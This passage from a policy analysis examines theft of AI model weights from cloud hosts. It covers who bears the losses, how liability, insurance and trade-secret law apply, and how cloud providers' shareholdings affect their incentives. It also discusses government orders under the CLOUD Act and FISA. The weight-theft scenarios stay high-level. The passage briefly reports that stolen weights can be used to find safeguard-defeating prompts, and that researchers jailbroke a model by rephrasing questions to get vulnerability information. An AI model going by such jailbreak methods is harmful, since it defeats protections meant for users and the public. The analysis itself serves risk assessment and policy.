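| Who loses | What they lose | Where they might recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its lead, some sales and the cost of investigating | Contract claim, insurance, trade-secret suit |
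| Provider | Fees, if customers leave, and its own investigation costs | Its insurance, and in case A perhaps the developer |
| Shareholders of either | Part of the share price | A fraud suit, if executives misled them |
| The developer's customers | Service during the clean-up, and some safety | Their own contracts with the developer |
| The public | Whatever the state or later thieves do with the model | Almost nowhere |

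**The developer's** loss depends on what the state does and how soon a better model replaces the stolen one. In a hypothetical case, a developer earning $2 billion a month from a model would lose $1.2 billion if the theft cut that revenue by a tenth for six months. A loss as large as the $60 billion in the SpaceX example would require lasting damage, for example if the thief also took the training methods and became a permanent rival.

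The provider might lose more business from other customers who no longer trust it with their secrets than from the developer, which may have nowhere else to go.

**Shareholders** of both companies would bear the losses that nobody reimbursed. They could sue if executives had lied about security, but CrowdStrike's investors lost such a suit because they had not shown a motive to mislead or severe recklessness, according to Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026). Even when a suit against the company succeeds, most of the payout comes from whoever owns the shares at the time.

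**The developer's customers** could also suffer. Someone who holds the weights can use them to find prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, then use those prompts against the developer's live service. The developer might have to restrict the service while it retrains the model.

**The public** has no contract with either company. Victims of a weapon or cyberattack built with the model would have to prove that the stolen copy made a difference, and that the developer or provider should be liable for a foreign state's crime. The passengers lost under a law about airlines, so their case is not a direct precedent, but it shows that a claim can fail before a court considers whether the company was careless. Legislatures could make such claims easier.

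### Why nobody may have to announce the theft

Most breach-notice laws protect people whose personal details have been stolen. In the United States, state laws typically require a company to notify residents if someone obtains their names together with items such as Social Security or bank account numbers. A file of weights contains no such records, but someone may be able to use it to reconstruct fragments of the training text. European data-protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A European regulator might therefore expect a notice if weights were stolen, though an American one probably wouldn't unless the thief had also copied users' conversations.

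California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A state that stole a model for its own intelligence work would not trigger that clause. Investors might learn of a theft sooner, because rules the US securities regulator adopted in 2023 require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The attorney general can allow a delay for national security. The theft of an AI company's best model would surely be material to that company, but it might be immaterial to a cloud provider as large as Amazon.

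Breach-notice laws commonly require a business that stores personal data for someone else to report a theft to the data's owner, but they don't extend this duty to model weights. Unless the developer has negotiated a duty to report, a cloud provider that finds signs of copying could delay telling the developer. Even a prompt warning can be distrusted. After the 2023 theft, some of Microsoft's customers mistook its messages for spam, and Congressman Don Bacon suspected that an email telling him to change his password was fraudulent.

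### What trade-secret law offers against a state

Weights fit the legal definition of a trade secret well. They are valuable because others don't have them, and their owner tries to keep them secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue anyone who steals a secret, or who uses one while knowing or having reason to know it was stolen. The owner can ask the court to stop the use and to award money based on the owner's losses or the thief's gains.

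A developer has much less legal recourse if a foreign government steals its weights. Foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts, and the exceptions rarely cover espionage. A federal judge cited this immunity in dismissing the Democratic National Committee's claims against Russia over the 2016 hack of the committee. A developer that won its suit would still have to find government assets it could seize.

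The developer would do better to sue a company that used the stolen model and sold products in the United States. It would first have to identify its model inside the company's service, and a careful thief could make that difficult by retraining the model. If the state published the weights, they would no longer be secret. The developer could still sue whoever published them, but not everyone who innocently downloaded the file.

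Prosecutors can act where a private suit fails. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret for a foreign government's benefit. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, under that law for taking files about Google's AI data centres. The authorities could arrest Ding because he was in the United States, but intelligence officers who work from their own country rarely face trial. A conviction also wouldn't repay the developer's loss.

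A developer that sues also has to show that it took reasonable measures to protect the secret. Keeping copies with several hosts doesn't rule this out if the contracts require confidentiality. But a defendant would ask how many people could reach the weights and whether anyone had checked the hosts, and a developer that had never inspected its hosts' buildings would have trouble answering.

### War exclusions and other limits on insurance

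Insurance policies usually exclude acts of war, and insurers have tried to apply this exclusion to state cyberattacks. In 2017 Russia released destructive software called NotPetya, which spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets and cost the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion. Merck's insurers cited an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023 because the wording didn't apply to an attack on a company with no part in a military conflict. The parties settled in January 2024.

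Insurers have since rewritten their policies. Lloyd's of London, the largest specialist insurance market, told its members to exclude some state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies from March 2023. At a minimum, they had to exclude attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. Copying model weights does neither, so the minimum exclusion probably wouldn't apply. Some policies exclude any cyber operation by a state, and that exclusion might well apply to the theft. The insurer would normally have to prove that a state was responsible, and governments don't always disclose what they know about who carried out an attack.

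Other limits would matter more than the war clause. Cyber policies mainly cover the costs of investigating a breach, restoring systems and notifying people, plus income lost while systems are down. They commonly exclude the value of stolen trade secrets, which would be most of a developer's loss. The sums insured are also too small. Capital One had $400 million of cover in 2019, less than 1% of the loss in the SpaceX example.

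Airlines' experience suggests that insurers can take years to pay for even covered losses. In January 2026, Southwest was still in court over the cost of a computer failure ten years earlier. A judge sided with the airline that month on the meaning of "but for" in its policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. United's insurer refuses to pay for the CrowdStrike outage, saying others have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. A developer that recovered some money from its cloud provider could face the same objection from its insurer.

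An insurer that pays a customer's claim usually takes over the customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss, which could be the cloud provider. But the insurer gets only the rights the customer had, so the liability cap and exclusions in the hosting contract would limit it too.

### Who would pay in each of the five cases

The past incidents are closest to cases A and D, and are much less useful as a guide to the others. The table assumes that the developer is an ordinary tenant and that a state has the weights.

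| Case | Nearest precedent | Who would probably take the blame | What stands between the developer and compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stolen employee login | Capital One, Snowflake | Developer | The provider may have broken no promise |
| B: flaw in the virtualization layer | None of the four | Provider, if it ignored a known flaw | Proof of carelessness, then the contract's limits |
| C: recruited technician | Ding's prosecution, loosely | Technician, then provider | The technician can't pay, and the provider may disown the act |
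| D: forged logins | Microsoft, 2023 | Provider | The contract's limits, and evidence that the provider holds |
| E: altered firmware | CrowdStrike, loosely | Chip supplier | No contract with the supplier |

In case A, the developer would bear nearly all of the private loss, and its own carelessness could also weaken a trade-secret suit. The plaintiffs suing Snowflake may slightly improve the developer's chances of recovering money from its provider. If they persuade a court that a provider should have required stronger logins, the developer could make the same argument, though it would be less convincing from a company with its own security department than from individuals such as Los Angeles schoolchildren.

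None of the four incidents shows who would pay in Case C. Employers are generally liable for what their staff do as part of the job, which does not include a technician spying for a foreign government. The developer could still claim that the provider vetted or supervised the technician poorly. Criminal law is more useful in this case than in the others because the thief is within reach of the police.

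In case D the developer would have its strongest claim, especially if other providers had safeguards that its own provider lacked. Proving gross negligence might then let it recover more than the cap, if the courts follow the reasoning that Delta hopes for. But a developer can hardly prove how careless its provider was if the provider itself doesn't know what happened, and Microsoft failed to find out how it lost its key.

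The developer in case E probably never bought anything from the company that made the altered part. Courts in many American states don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses between businesses that have no contract, so the developer would be left with only its claim against the cloud provider over the inspection. The provider has a contract with the supplier, but would have little reason to claim for a loss that its own terms make the developer bear.

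## Whether owning shares in a developer makes a cloud provider protect it better

A cloud provider that owns shares in a developer loses money if a theft lowers the developer's value, whatever their contract says. This loss doesn't depend on anyone proving how the thief got in, and no liability cap limits it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own shares in developers whose models they host, and a fall in the value of those shares could cost them more than any lawsuit.

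### Stakes and spending in late 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Suppliers bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale at the same price. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) took the two largest suppliers' stakes from the final prospectus. The OpenAI rows in the table are based on company announcements and are less certain.

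| Developer | Investor | Stake | Spending promised to the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6% | At least $110.0 billion |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Undisclosed, probably under 2% | At least $44.9 billion |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | Roughly 27% in October 2025 | $250 billion |
| OpenAI | Amazon | About 6%, once fully paid | About $138 billion |

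Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and it also joined the private sale. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reported that Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each. Broadcom bought about $1 billion, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). That left about $5 billion for Microsoft and three chip companies together.

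Microsoft gave the 27% figure when OpenAI restructured, and later share sales have probably reduced its stake. Amazon's 6% is an estimate based on dividing its promised $50 billion by OpenAI's $840 billion valuation in the February 2026 funding round. Nvidia, which supplies chips to both developers, promised OpenAI $30 billion in the same round.

Investment and spending are often tied together. For example, Zinner explained that Google's $10 billion purchase halved the $20 billion of further financing that Anthropic could request from Google.

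Amazon's interest in Anthropic is larger than 14.6% because it also holds notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each. If it exchanged them all, it would own 23.6%, but it can exchange them only while its stake is at or below 12%, a limit it chose not to waive for the public sale. Because the exchange prices are so far below $83, the notes gain and lose value almost exactly as shares do.

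Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic that carry no votes. Anthropic gave its co-founders' company 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. Amazon and Google therefore can't use their shares to make Anthropic spend more on security, though they can still spend more themselves.

### What a 14% stake does in the worked example

A provider that owns a fraction q of a developer bears q of the developer's loss from a theft, so it should spend more to prevent one than a provider with no shares. A stake of 14% is halfway between Amazon's and Google's. It is also roughly what Google held before the public sale, according to court documents that Fortune (2026) cited.

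In the earlier example, a theft costs the developer $10 billion and everyone outside the two firms $20 billion. If the provider has no stake in the developer, it makes no effort. With a 14% stake, it would lose $1.4 billion in a theft.

If the two firms' defences add up, the provider raises its effort from 0 to 0.014, and the probability of theft falls from 0.70 to 0.686. If the weaker defence decides the outcome, each unit of the provider's effort reduces the probability twice as much, as long as the developer matches it. The provider then raises its effort to 0.028, and the probability can fall from 0.80 to 0.744. In both versions, the probability that is best for the two firms jointly is 0.60.

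| Provider's stake | Defences add up | Weaker defence decides, at best |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| 14% | 0.686 | 0.744 |
| 23.6%, Amazon's if it exchanged its notes | 0.676 | 0.706 |
| 50% | 0.650 | 0.600 |

Shares have one advantage over a refund, in that they don't weaken the developer's reason to be careful as a refund does. The developer's managers still count the full $10 billion loss, because they are supposed to act for all the company's owners, and the provider counts $1.4 billion of the same loss. The fractions of the loss that the two firms count therefore add up to 1.14 instead of 1. If the managers ignored the part that falls on the provider, the developer's effort would drop from 0.1 to 0.086. Where defences add up, that would cancel the whole benefit and return the probability to 0.70.

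The stake also does little about harm to outsiders. Where defences add up, it lowers the total cost to society from $21.50 billion to about $21.09 billion, compared with $15 billion at the social optimum. Even a provider that owned the whole developer would leave the probability of theft at 0.60, because it would still ignore the $20 billion in harm to other people.

These small percentages can still mean a lot of money. At $83 a share, Amazon's shares are worth about $161 billion, and exchanging the notes would add about $128 billion. If news of a theft cut the share price by 10%, Amazon would lose about $29 billion. With a 1% annual chance of a theft through its systems, its expected loss would be $290 million a year, compared with $10 million for SpaceX in the contract example. Amazon could profitably spend $100 million a year on precautions that halved the risk, because they would save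 it $145 million. A host that faced only SpaceX's liability would save just $5 million from the same precautions, so it wouldn't take them.

So a stake can justify a serious security programme, but not one as large as the developer would want if it ran the building itself. This assumes the investor loses at least its share of the damage, which is doubtful for several reasons.

### Rights to the technology

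*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It draws on contracts and internal documents that the FTC ordered all five companies to supply. That evidence ends in September 2024, when Google's publicly known investment in Anthropic was $2.55 billion, compared with about $33 billion now. The published version redacts many names and terms. The staff focused more on competition than on theft, but much of what they found also matters for security.

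More than one partnership gave the cloud provider access to core technology, such as models, training methods and source code. In some cases the provider could test or sell it. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other, and a company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one provider could see the answers its partner's models produced and planned to train its own models on them.

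Microsoft's rights are the best documented. Under the October 2025 agreement, it can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and it said it keeps rights to model weights and the code that runs them. It can therefore hold OpenAI's weights for its own purposes as well as on OpenAI's behalf. Amazon hosts Claude and sells it to Bedrock customers. It has also built Claude into its Alexa voice assistant, according to a press report that FTC staff cited.

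Each such right can create another copy of the model to steal or give more people access to one. Suppose an attacker steals the login of a Microsoft researcher who has permission to read OpenAI's weights. This is case A, except that the careless employee works for the provider, and OpenAI may have no say over how that researcher logs in. Similarly, visiting engineers may understand a model's architecture well enough to explain it to a thief, and the two companies may be unsure which of them should vet these engineers.

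These rights can also make a provider reluctant to block its own access. A provider that learns from its partner's models, or trains on their answers, could no longer do so if the developer put everything in enclaves that the provider couldn't read. A developer could encrypt its weights and still allow access to answers, but this is harder to arrange the more access it has sold.

A partner with its own rights to the technology may also suffer less if the developer fails. In a November 2023 interview that the FTC staff quoted, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing and data to continue the work. Theft would still hurt Microsoft, because it sells OpenAI's models, and a foreign company offering a stolen copy at a low price would take customers from both companies.

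The FTC staff also described "circular spending", in which the developer has to spend much of an investor's money on the investor's own cloud. One provider wrote internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the machines it had built for the partner or use them itself. This arrangement limits how much of its original investment a provider can lose, but that matters less for Amazon's stake in Anthropic today. Amazon put in about $18 billion but could now lose far more than that, and the larger amount should influence its behaviour.

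### An investor with models of its own

Google and Amazon have their own models, Gemini and Nova, and Google sells Gemini to many of the businesses Anthropic wants as customers. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It called the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate", and warned that the cloud providers might learn things about its operations that help them compete. Lichtenberg reported that Lina Khan, who led the FTC when it began its study, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

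Competition reduces the effect of the stake quite quickly. If the provider's own models win a tenth of the value the developer loses, the provider gains $1 billion in the example and its net loss drops from $1.4 billion to $0.4 billion. The probability of theft is then 0.696 where defences add up, and 0.784 at best where only the weaker one counts. If the provider wins 14%, the stake has no effect. Above 14%, the provider would profit from the theft, leaving aside fees and reputation.

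A provider that competes with the developer is more likely to gain from a theft that embarrasses the developer than from one that creates a strong new competitor. Customers might move to Gemini if they stopped trusting Anthropic with their data. But if a state gave Claude's weights to companies in its own country, those companies would compete with Gemini and Nova too. Google would then have a reason to prevent the theft even if it owned no part of Anthropic.

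Owning shares in two developers similarly weakens a cloud provider's incentive to protect either one. Suppose a theft reduces Anthropic's value by $10 billion and OpenAI gains half of that. Amazon would lose $1.46 billion on its Anthropic shares and gain about $0.3 billion on a 6% stake in OpenAI. That gain would reduce its incentive to protect Anthropic by about a fifth.

Microsoft's position is much worse for Anthropic. If Microsoft owned 1% of Anthropic and a quarter of OpenAI, the same theft would cost it $0.1 billion on its Anthropic shares and earn it $1.25 billion on its OpenAI shares. It would then have a financial reason to protect OpenAI's weights better than Anthropic's, although it has promised to host both. This doesn't make Microsoft likely to neglect Anthropic on purpose, since the same guards may protect both models and a theft from its buildings would frighten its other customers.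 But Anthropic can't count Microsoft's investment as a reason to trust it.

Shared ownership may also help security. An investor in both developers gains twice from an improvement that works for both, and it has a reason to warn one about an attack it notices on the other. These incentives could matter a lot in cases B and E, where one flaw can expose every model on the same kind of machine.

### Amazon and Anthropic's withdrawn models

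In June 2026, Amazon took a step that preceded, and may have helped cause, a US Commerce Department ban on foreign nationals using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline. Fortune estimated at the time that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth $135 billion to $160 billion.

A single source told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among several technology leaders who raised concerns about the models' security risks that week. The Straits Times carried the story as *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, went further and attributed the chain of events to a phone call from Jassy.

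*Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) summarised media reports that Amazon researchers tested Fable after its release and found they could get information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Amazon took this finding to the White House, and the export control followed. Some reports suggested that Amazon had gone to Anthropic first.

The press therefore established fairly well that Amazon raised the alarm before the order. It did not establish that the government would have left the models alone if Amazon had kept quiet, since Jassy was not the only one to complain. Amazon's motive is also unsettled. The generous explanation is that the researchers were alarmed by what they saw. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, thought Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". Another analyst, Dion Hinchcliffe, noted that Amazon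 was behind in building the best models and so had little to lose if the leader had a setback.

Experts also disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models could find the same ones without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for a model that writes secure code.

The dispute was about a jailbreak rather than stolen weights, so it is only indirect evidence about how Amazon guards its data centres. It shows that a very large stake didn't stop Amazon from acting against Anthropic's immediate commercial interest. If Amazon was hoping to slow a competitor, this weakens the argument that shares align a provider's interests with the developer's. If it was worried about public safety, it acted as someone concerned about external losses would want a provider to act. But its shares still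 don't explain why it did so, because they gave it a reason to say nothing or to tell only Anthropic.

### Fees, reputation and the people who decide

A provider has other reasons to protect a developer, most obviously the revenue from hosting it, and these may matter more than its shares. Anthropic's minimum commitments average about $11 billion a year to Amazon and nearly $17 billion a year to Google. Cloud marketplaces also produced about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the providers keep a fee on those sales. OpenAI similarly paid Microsoft about 81% of its cost of revenue in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

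But this income gives a provider a reason to prevent theft only if a theft could reduce it, and Anthropic normally owes the minimum payments regardless. AIStockWire found an exception in an amended filing of 10 November. Anthropic can end its agreements with Google, Amazon or Microsoft if the supplier commits a material breach and doesn't fix it. If a theft counted as such a breach, Amazon could lose most of a $110 billion contract, which would worry it more than a fall in the share price. Whether a theft counts depends on how the contract defines the provider's security duties. A provider could also argue that it had fixed the breach by dismissing the technician or replacing the key, even though the weights had already been stolen.

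Resale fees are more at risk because customers can leave without proving a breach. The rest of the provider's cloud business is also more at risk, because other customers can worry about their own data without knowing exactly who was at fault. This applies equally to Microsoft, even though the shares it owns give it the opposite incentive. However, reputation works best as an incentive to prevent thefts that become public.

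The price of a developer's shares won't fall on the day of a theft that nobody discovers, though it may fall later if the thief becomes a competitor. A cloud provider that owns shares and finds signs of copying in its own systems could therefore protect the value of its stake by staying silent. Securities law would restrict it from selling the shares while it knew something that other investors didn't, but owning them doesn't encourage it to tell the developer quickly. A contractual duty to report is therefore more important when the provider has a large stake.

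A stake may still get the attention of a provider's directors. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon recorded $62.9 billion of gains on private investments, mostly from Anthropic, so a sharp fall in Anthropic's value would show clearly in Amazon's results. With that much at risk, directors could reasonably ask how many people can access Claude's weights before anything goes wrong. They could also decide that Anthropic's security is Anthropic's responsibility, which is roughly how the published tables assign it.

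The people who set the budget for guards and staff vetting are further from the investment. According to FTC staff, one provider has said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and its cloud contract, although internal documents at several companies suggested that the companies saw the two deals as linked. A data-centre manager who cuts vetting costs may get credit for the saving and never hear how it affects a shareholding managed elsewhere in the company. After the 2023 email theft, Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security, which probably influences such decisions more directly than its stake in OpenAI does.

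## When a government can order the provider to hand over weights

Even a cloud provider with strong reasons to protect a developer's weights may have to hand them over if a government orders it to. To the developer, this can look much like case C, because a technician in a rented building copies the files and perhaps nobody tells the developer. But the recruited technician in case C commits a crime, while a provider that refuses a valid order risks being held in contempt. The developer also has less recourse than after a theft. AWS's promise not to access a customer's content has an exception for obeying the law, and the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2703* bars lawsuits against a provider for complying with a warrant or court order.

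A government can order a cloud provider to hand over a developer's weights because the developer keeps them on rented servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seeking Enterprise Customer Data Held by Cloud Service Providers* (2017) explains that before cloud services, prosecutors who wanted a company's files had to approach the company, because the servers were on its own premises. Now they can approach either the company or its provider. A developer that kept its weights on its own premises would normally at least know that a government had demanded them.

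### Microsoft's Dublin data centre and the CLOUD Act

The American law that worries foreign customers most is the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act of 2018, or CLOUD Act, which grew out of a drug investigation. According to Justia's summary of *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), federal agents obtained a warrant in 2013 for a Microsoft customer's emails. Microsoft stored the messages in Dublin and asked the court to cancel the warrant for them. The court refused and held Microsoft in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that decision because the law didn't authorise searches abroad.

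Congress changed the law in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The government then replaced its warrant with a new one. In April, the U.S. Supreme Court (2018) declared the dispute moot without deciding what the old law had meant.

The CLOUD Act amended the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that governs when providers must give customers' data to investigators. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2713, a covered provider must now disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is stored inside or outside the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice maintains that this only restored the practice before the appeals court's ruling. The Canadian study *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (Balsillie Papers, 2026) says it "fundamentally expanded" American reach. Either way, a provider can be required to disclose a file it has moved to another country if it can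 still retrieve it.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* explains that a U.S. order can cover files the provider possesses or controls, regardless of who owns them. The provider can be foreign, as long as it does enough business in the United States for a court there to have authority over it.

### Warrants, orders and objections

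The kind of order investigators need depends on what they want.

| What investigators want | What they need | Notice to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of files stored with a cloud provider | A warrant | Not required |
| The same contents, by another route | A subpoena, or a court order based on specific facts | Required, but investigators can have it delayed |
| Other records about a customer | A warrant or a court order based on specific facts | Not required for records |
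| Name, address, connection times and payment details | A subpoena | Not required |

To get a warrant, investigators must persuade a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The court order requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the material is relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* says US investigators can compel contents only with a warrant, a stricter rule than the statute's text sets.

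Without a judge's approval, investigators can also ask a provider to preserve evidence for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek an order. If this power covers weights, a developer that moved to another provider could leave behind a copy that it couldn't delete and might not know about.

The CLOUD Act gave providers a new but narrow ground for objecting. Within 14 days, a provider can ask the court to cancel or change an order for contents if it reasonably believes that the customer is not American and doesn't live in the United States, and that disclosure risks breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign country. Only countries that have an agreement with the United States under the Act can qualify. The court then weighs the interests of both countries, the penalties the provider might face, and whether investigators could get the information another way. The provider normally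 doesn't have to hand anything over while the court decides.

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, so their hosts can't use this objection. For a customer in a country without an agreement, the provider has to rely on comity, the older and less precise principle that courts should respect other countries' laws. A provider can also object that a court order asks for an unusually large amount of data or is too burdensome. Weights run to terabytes, but cloud providers move files that size every day and would struggle to show that handing them over is a burden.

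The agreements also let foreign investigators send orders directly to American providers. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) lists agreements in force with the United Kingdom and Australia. Salgado (2025) urged the US government to finalise others with Canada and the European Union in *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits*, but a Canadian agreement still depended on negotiation in March 2026, according to Balsillie Papers. These agreements cover only serious crime, and foreign orders under them may not intentionally target the data of Americans or of anyone in the United States, so British police couldn't use theirs to demand Claude's weights from Amazon.

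### Whether the CLOUD Act covers model weights

No court is known to have ruled on this, so the answer has to come from the statute's definitions.

**Is the host a covered service?** Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave are almost certainly covered. The U.S. Code defines a "remote computing service" as "the provision to the public of computer storage or processing services" by electronic means, and the Department of Justice counts cloud storage as one. A host with a single customer is harder to classify. Theseus Infrastructure, which will run data centres only for Anthropic, could argue that it offers nothing to the public.

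**Are weights "contents"?** The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2510* defines an electronic communication as nearly any transfer of data by wire, radio or similar means, which would include a developer uploading its weights to a provider. The law on remote computing also covers material "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent. That describes training well, since the developer sends text and code and the provider's chips turn them into weights.

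A developer could reply that Congress meant the law to cover messages. The "contents" of a communication are information about its "substance, purport, or meaning", and a file of numbers that a company sends to its own storage doesn't mean anything to a recipient. The government's reading fits the text better, but a judge might hesitate to apply a law about communications to model weights.

Winning that argument might not help the developer. If weights aren't contents, the government could call them "other information pertaining to" a customer, which it can get with a court order instead of a warrant. If the Stored Communications Act doesn't apply at all, investigators could try an ordinary subpoena or search warrant against whoever holds the file.

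The rules on contents apply to files that a provider keeps on a customer's behalf, solely to store or process them. A provider holds weights for a customer if the developer is an ordinary tenant. On Bedrock, however, Anthropic is AWS's supplier. Microsoft may also fall outside the rules for the OpenAI models it has its own right to use. In both cases, investigators could argue that the provider is just a company with evidence in its own files.

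A provider possesses the encrypted weights it stores, so it would probably have to hand them over even if it can't decrypt them. It can't hand over a key it doesn't have. AWS says the CLOUD Act gives investigators no new power to make providers decrypt data, and JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that the Department of Justice calls the Act "encryption neutral". Keeping the keys on its own machines therefore protects a developer legally as well as technically, because investigators who want readable weights have to come to the developer.

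The protection is weaker if the provider runs the key service. AWS says most of its services support customer-managed keys that AWS cannot access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warned that a provider's staff could bypass the rules of a key service they can access, and investigators could argue that a provider with that ability controls the key.

Copies in use are even harder to protect, because a working model needs decrypted weights. AWS says it can respond to an order only where it has the technical ability, and that its own staff can't get into its Nitro system. Courts haven't settled whether they can make a provider build a way in. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock an iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone by other means and dropped the case before a higher court could rule.

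### When prosecutors would ask the provider first

Even if the statute covers weights, investigators need a suspected crime to investigate. For example, they might suspect a developer of building its model with stolen trade secrets and want to examine the weights for evidence. Wanting the model for the government's own use isn't enough. The Department of Justice also says it doesn't use the Stored Communications Act to obtain foreign companies' trade secrets for the benefit of American ones.

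Under the department's 2017 guidance, prosecutors should seek data from the company itself if that is practical and won't compromise the investigation. The guidance allows exceptions when the company is devoted to crime, is likely to refuse or destroy evidence, or has nobody trustworthy to contact. Prosecutors should normally approach a large developer with a legal department directly, so a secret warrant to its host would most likely mean they suspected the developer. AWS says that since May 2023, prosecutors have also needed approval from the department's international office before compelling a provider in the United States to produce evidence they know is abroad.

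The department can change these internal policies without asking Congress. So far, though, disclosures of business customers' data from abroad seem rare. AWS says that since it began counting in 2020, it has not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States. Microsoft's report for the second half of 2025 does include a disclosure of a European customer's business content, according to Chavez. Such reports are incomplete, because companies can give the number of national-security demands only in broad ranges and can't describe sealed orders.

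### Surveillance orders and the 2024 definition of a provider

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies target foreigners abroad to collect foreign intelligence, even when no crime was suspected. A court approved the general procedures instead of each target. The law also let agencies order communications providers to help.

It was once unclear whether a data centre counted as such a provider. In 2022 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled that one company did not, but the company's name is redacted in the published *2022 FISC ECSP Opinion* (2023). The Brennan Center, a civil-liberties group, cites a *New York Times* report that it was a data centre for cloud computing. Congress widened the definition in 2024. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 1881* now includes any service provider with access to equipment that "is being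 or may be used" to transmit or store communications. It exempts businesses such as hotels and restaurants, but not data centres, and does not require a provider to serve the public. Theseus could therefore be covered even if the CLOUD Act did not apply to it. So could an employee or "custodian" of a covered company, possibly including a technician.

Congress then let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders to providers remain binding until they expire. A provider can challenge an order in the surveillance court, which can still hold the provider in contempt for disobeying it. Collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). In November, senior Democrats on the intelligence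 committees were trying to renew the law before the new Congress met, while Senator Ron Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms. One pending bill would narrow the definition of a provider. Without a renewal, agencies will generally have to show a court that each target is probably a foreign power or its agent.

Section 702 gave agencies no power to target Americans or anyone in the United States, so they couldn't properly use it to take Anthropic's weights from Amazon. A French developer has no such protection, but the government would still have to treat its weights as foreign intelligence. That would be easier if, for example, a foreign army relied on the model. No known public ruling addresses the question, though a secret one could exist.

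An order to assist with surveillance may also require more of a provider than an order to produce a file. A provider without the developer's key has nothing readable to disclose, but an agency could ask it to help capture the weights while the model runs. Outsiders can't tell how much help a provider must give. American agencies can also tap networks abroad under Executive Order 12333 without involving a provider. For a foreign developer, this tapping is closer to the thefts in the five cases than to a court order, and the same defences apply.

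### What other governments can demand

Many countries besides the United States claim the power to obtain data held abroad. More than 60 countries have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires members to be able to compel companies in their territory to produce data those companies control. AWS points to a British law that lets investigators obtain data stored outside the United Kingdom, and to similar requirements in Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain. AWS has a commercial interest in making this comparison, but it is fair for criminal cases.

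A government can also order a company to weaken its defences. Salgado cites reports that the United Kingdom secretly tried to make Apple disable security features in one of its products worldwide. A similar order to a cloud provider could endanger weights stored in other countries, because providers tend to use the same key service and virtualization layer in many countries.

The data centre's location also matters, because police with a local warrant can enter and take machines, whoever owns them. Encrypted storage would protect the saved files, but a running copy of the weights would depend on the enclave's resistance to physical attack, which researchers defeated in 2025.

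### Three developers and their hosts

The table assumes that weights count as data the CLOUD Act covers, and that any investigation concerns a real crime.

| Arrangement | US criminal order to the host | Section 702 order to the host | Local government |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developer in an American provider's European data centre | Yes | No | Can order the local operator or search the building |
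| European developer on an American cloud | Yes, with a few more grounds for objecting | Possibly, under orders still in force | Can also order the developer directly |
| American developer with a foreign host abroad | Only if the host has enough ties to the United States | No | Can order the host or search the building |

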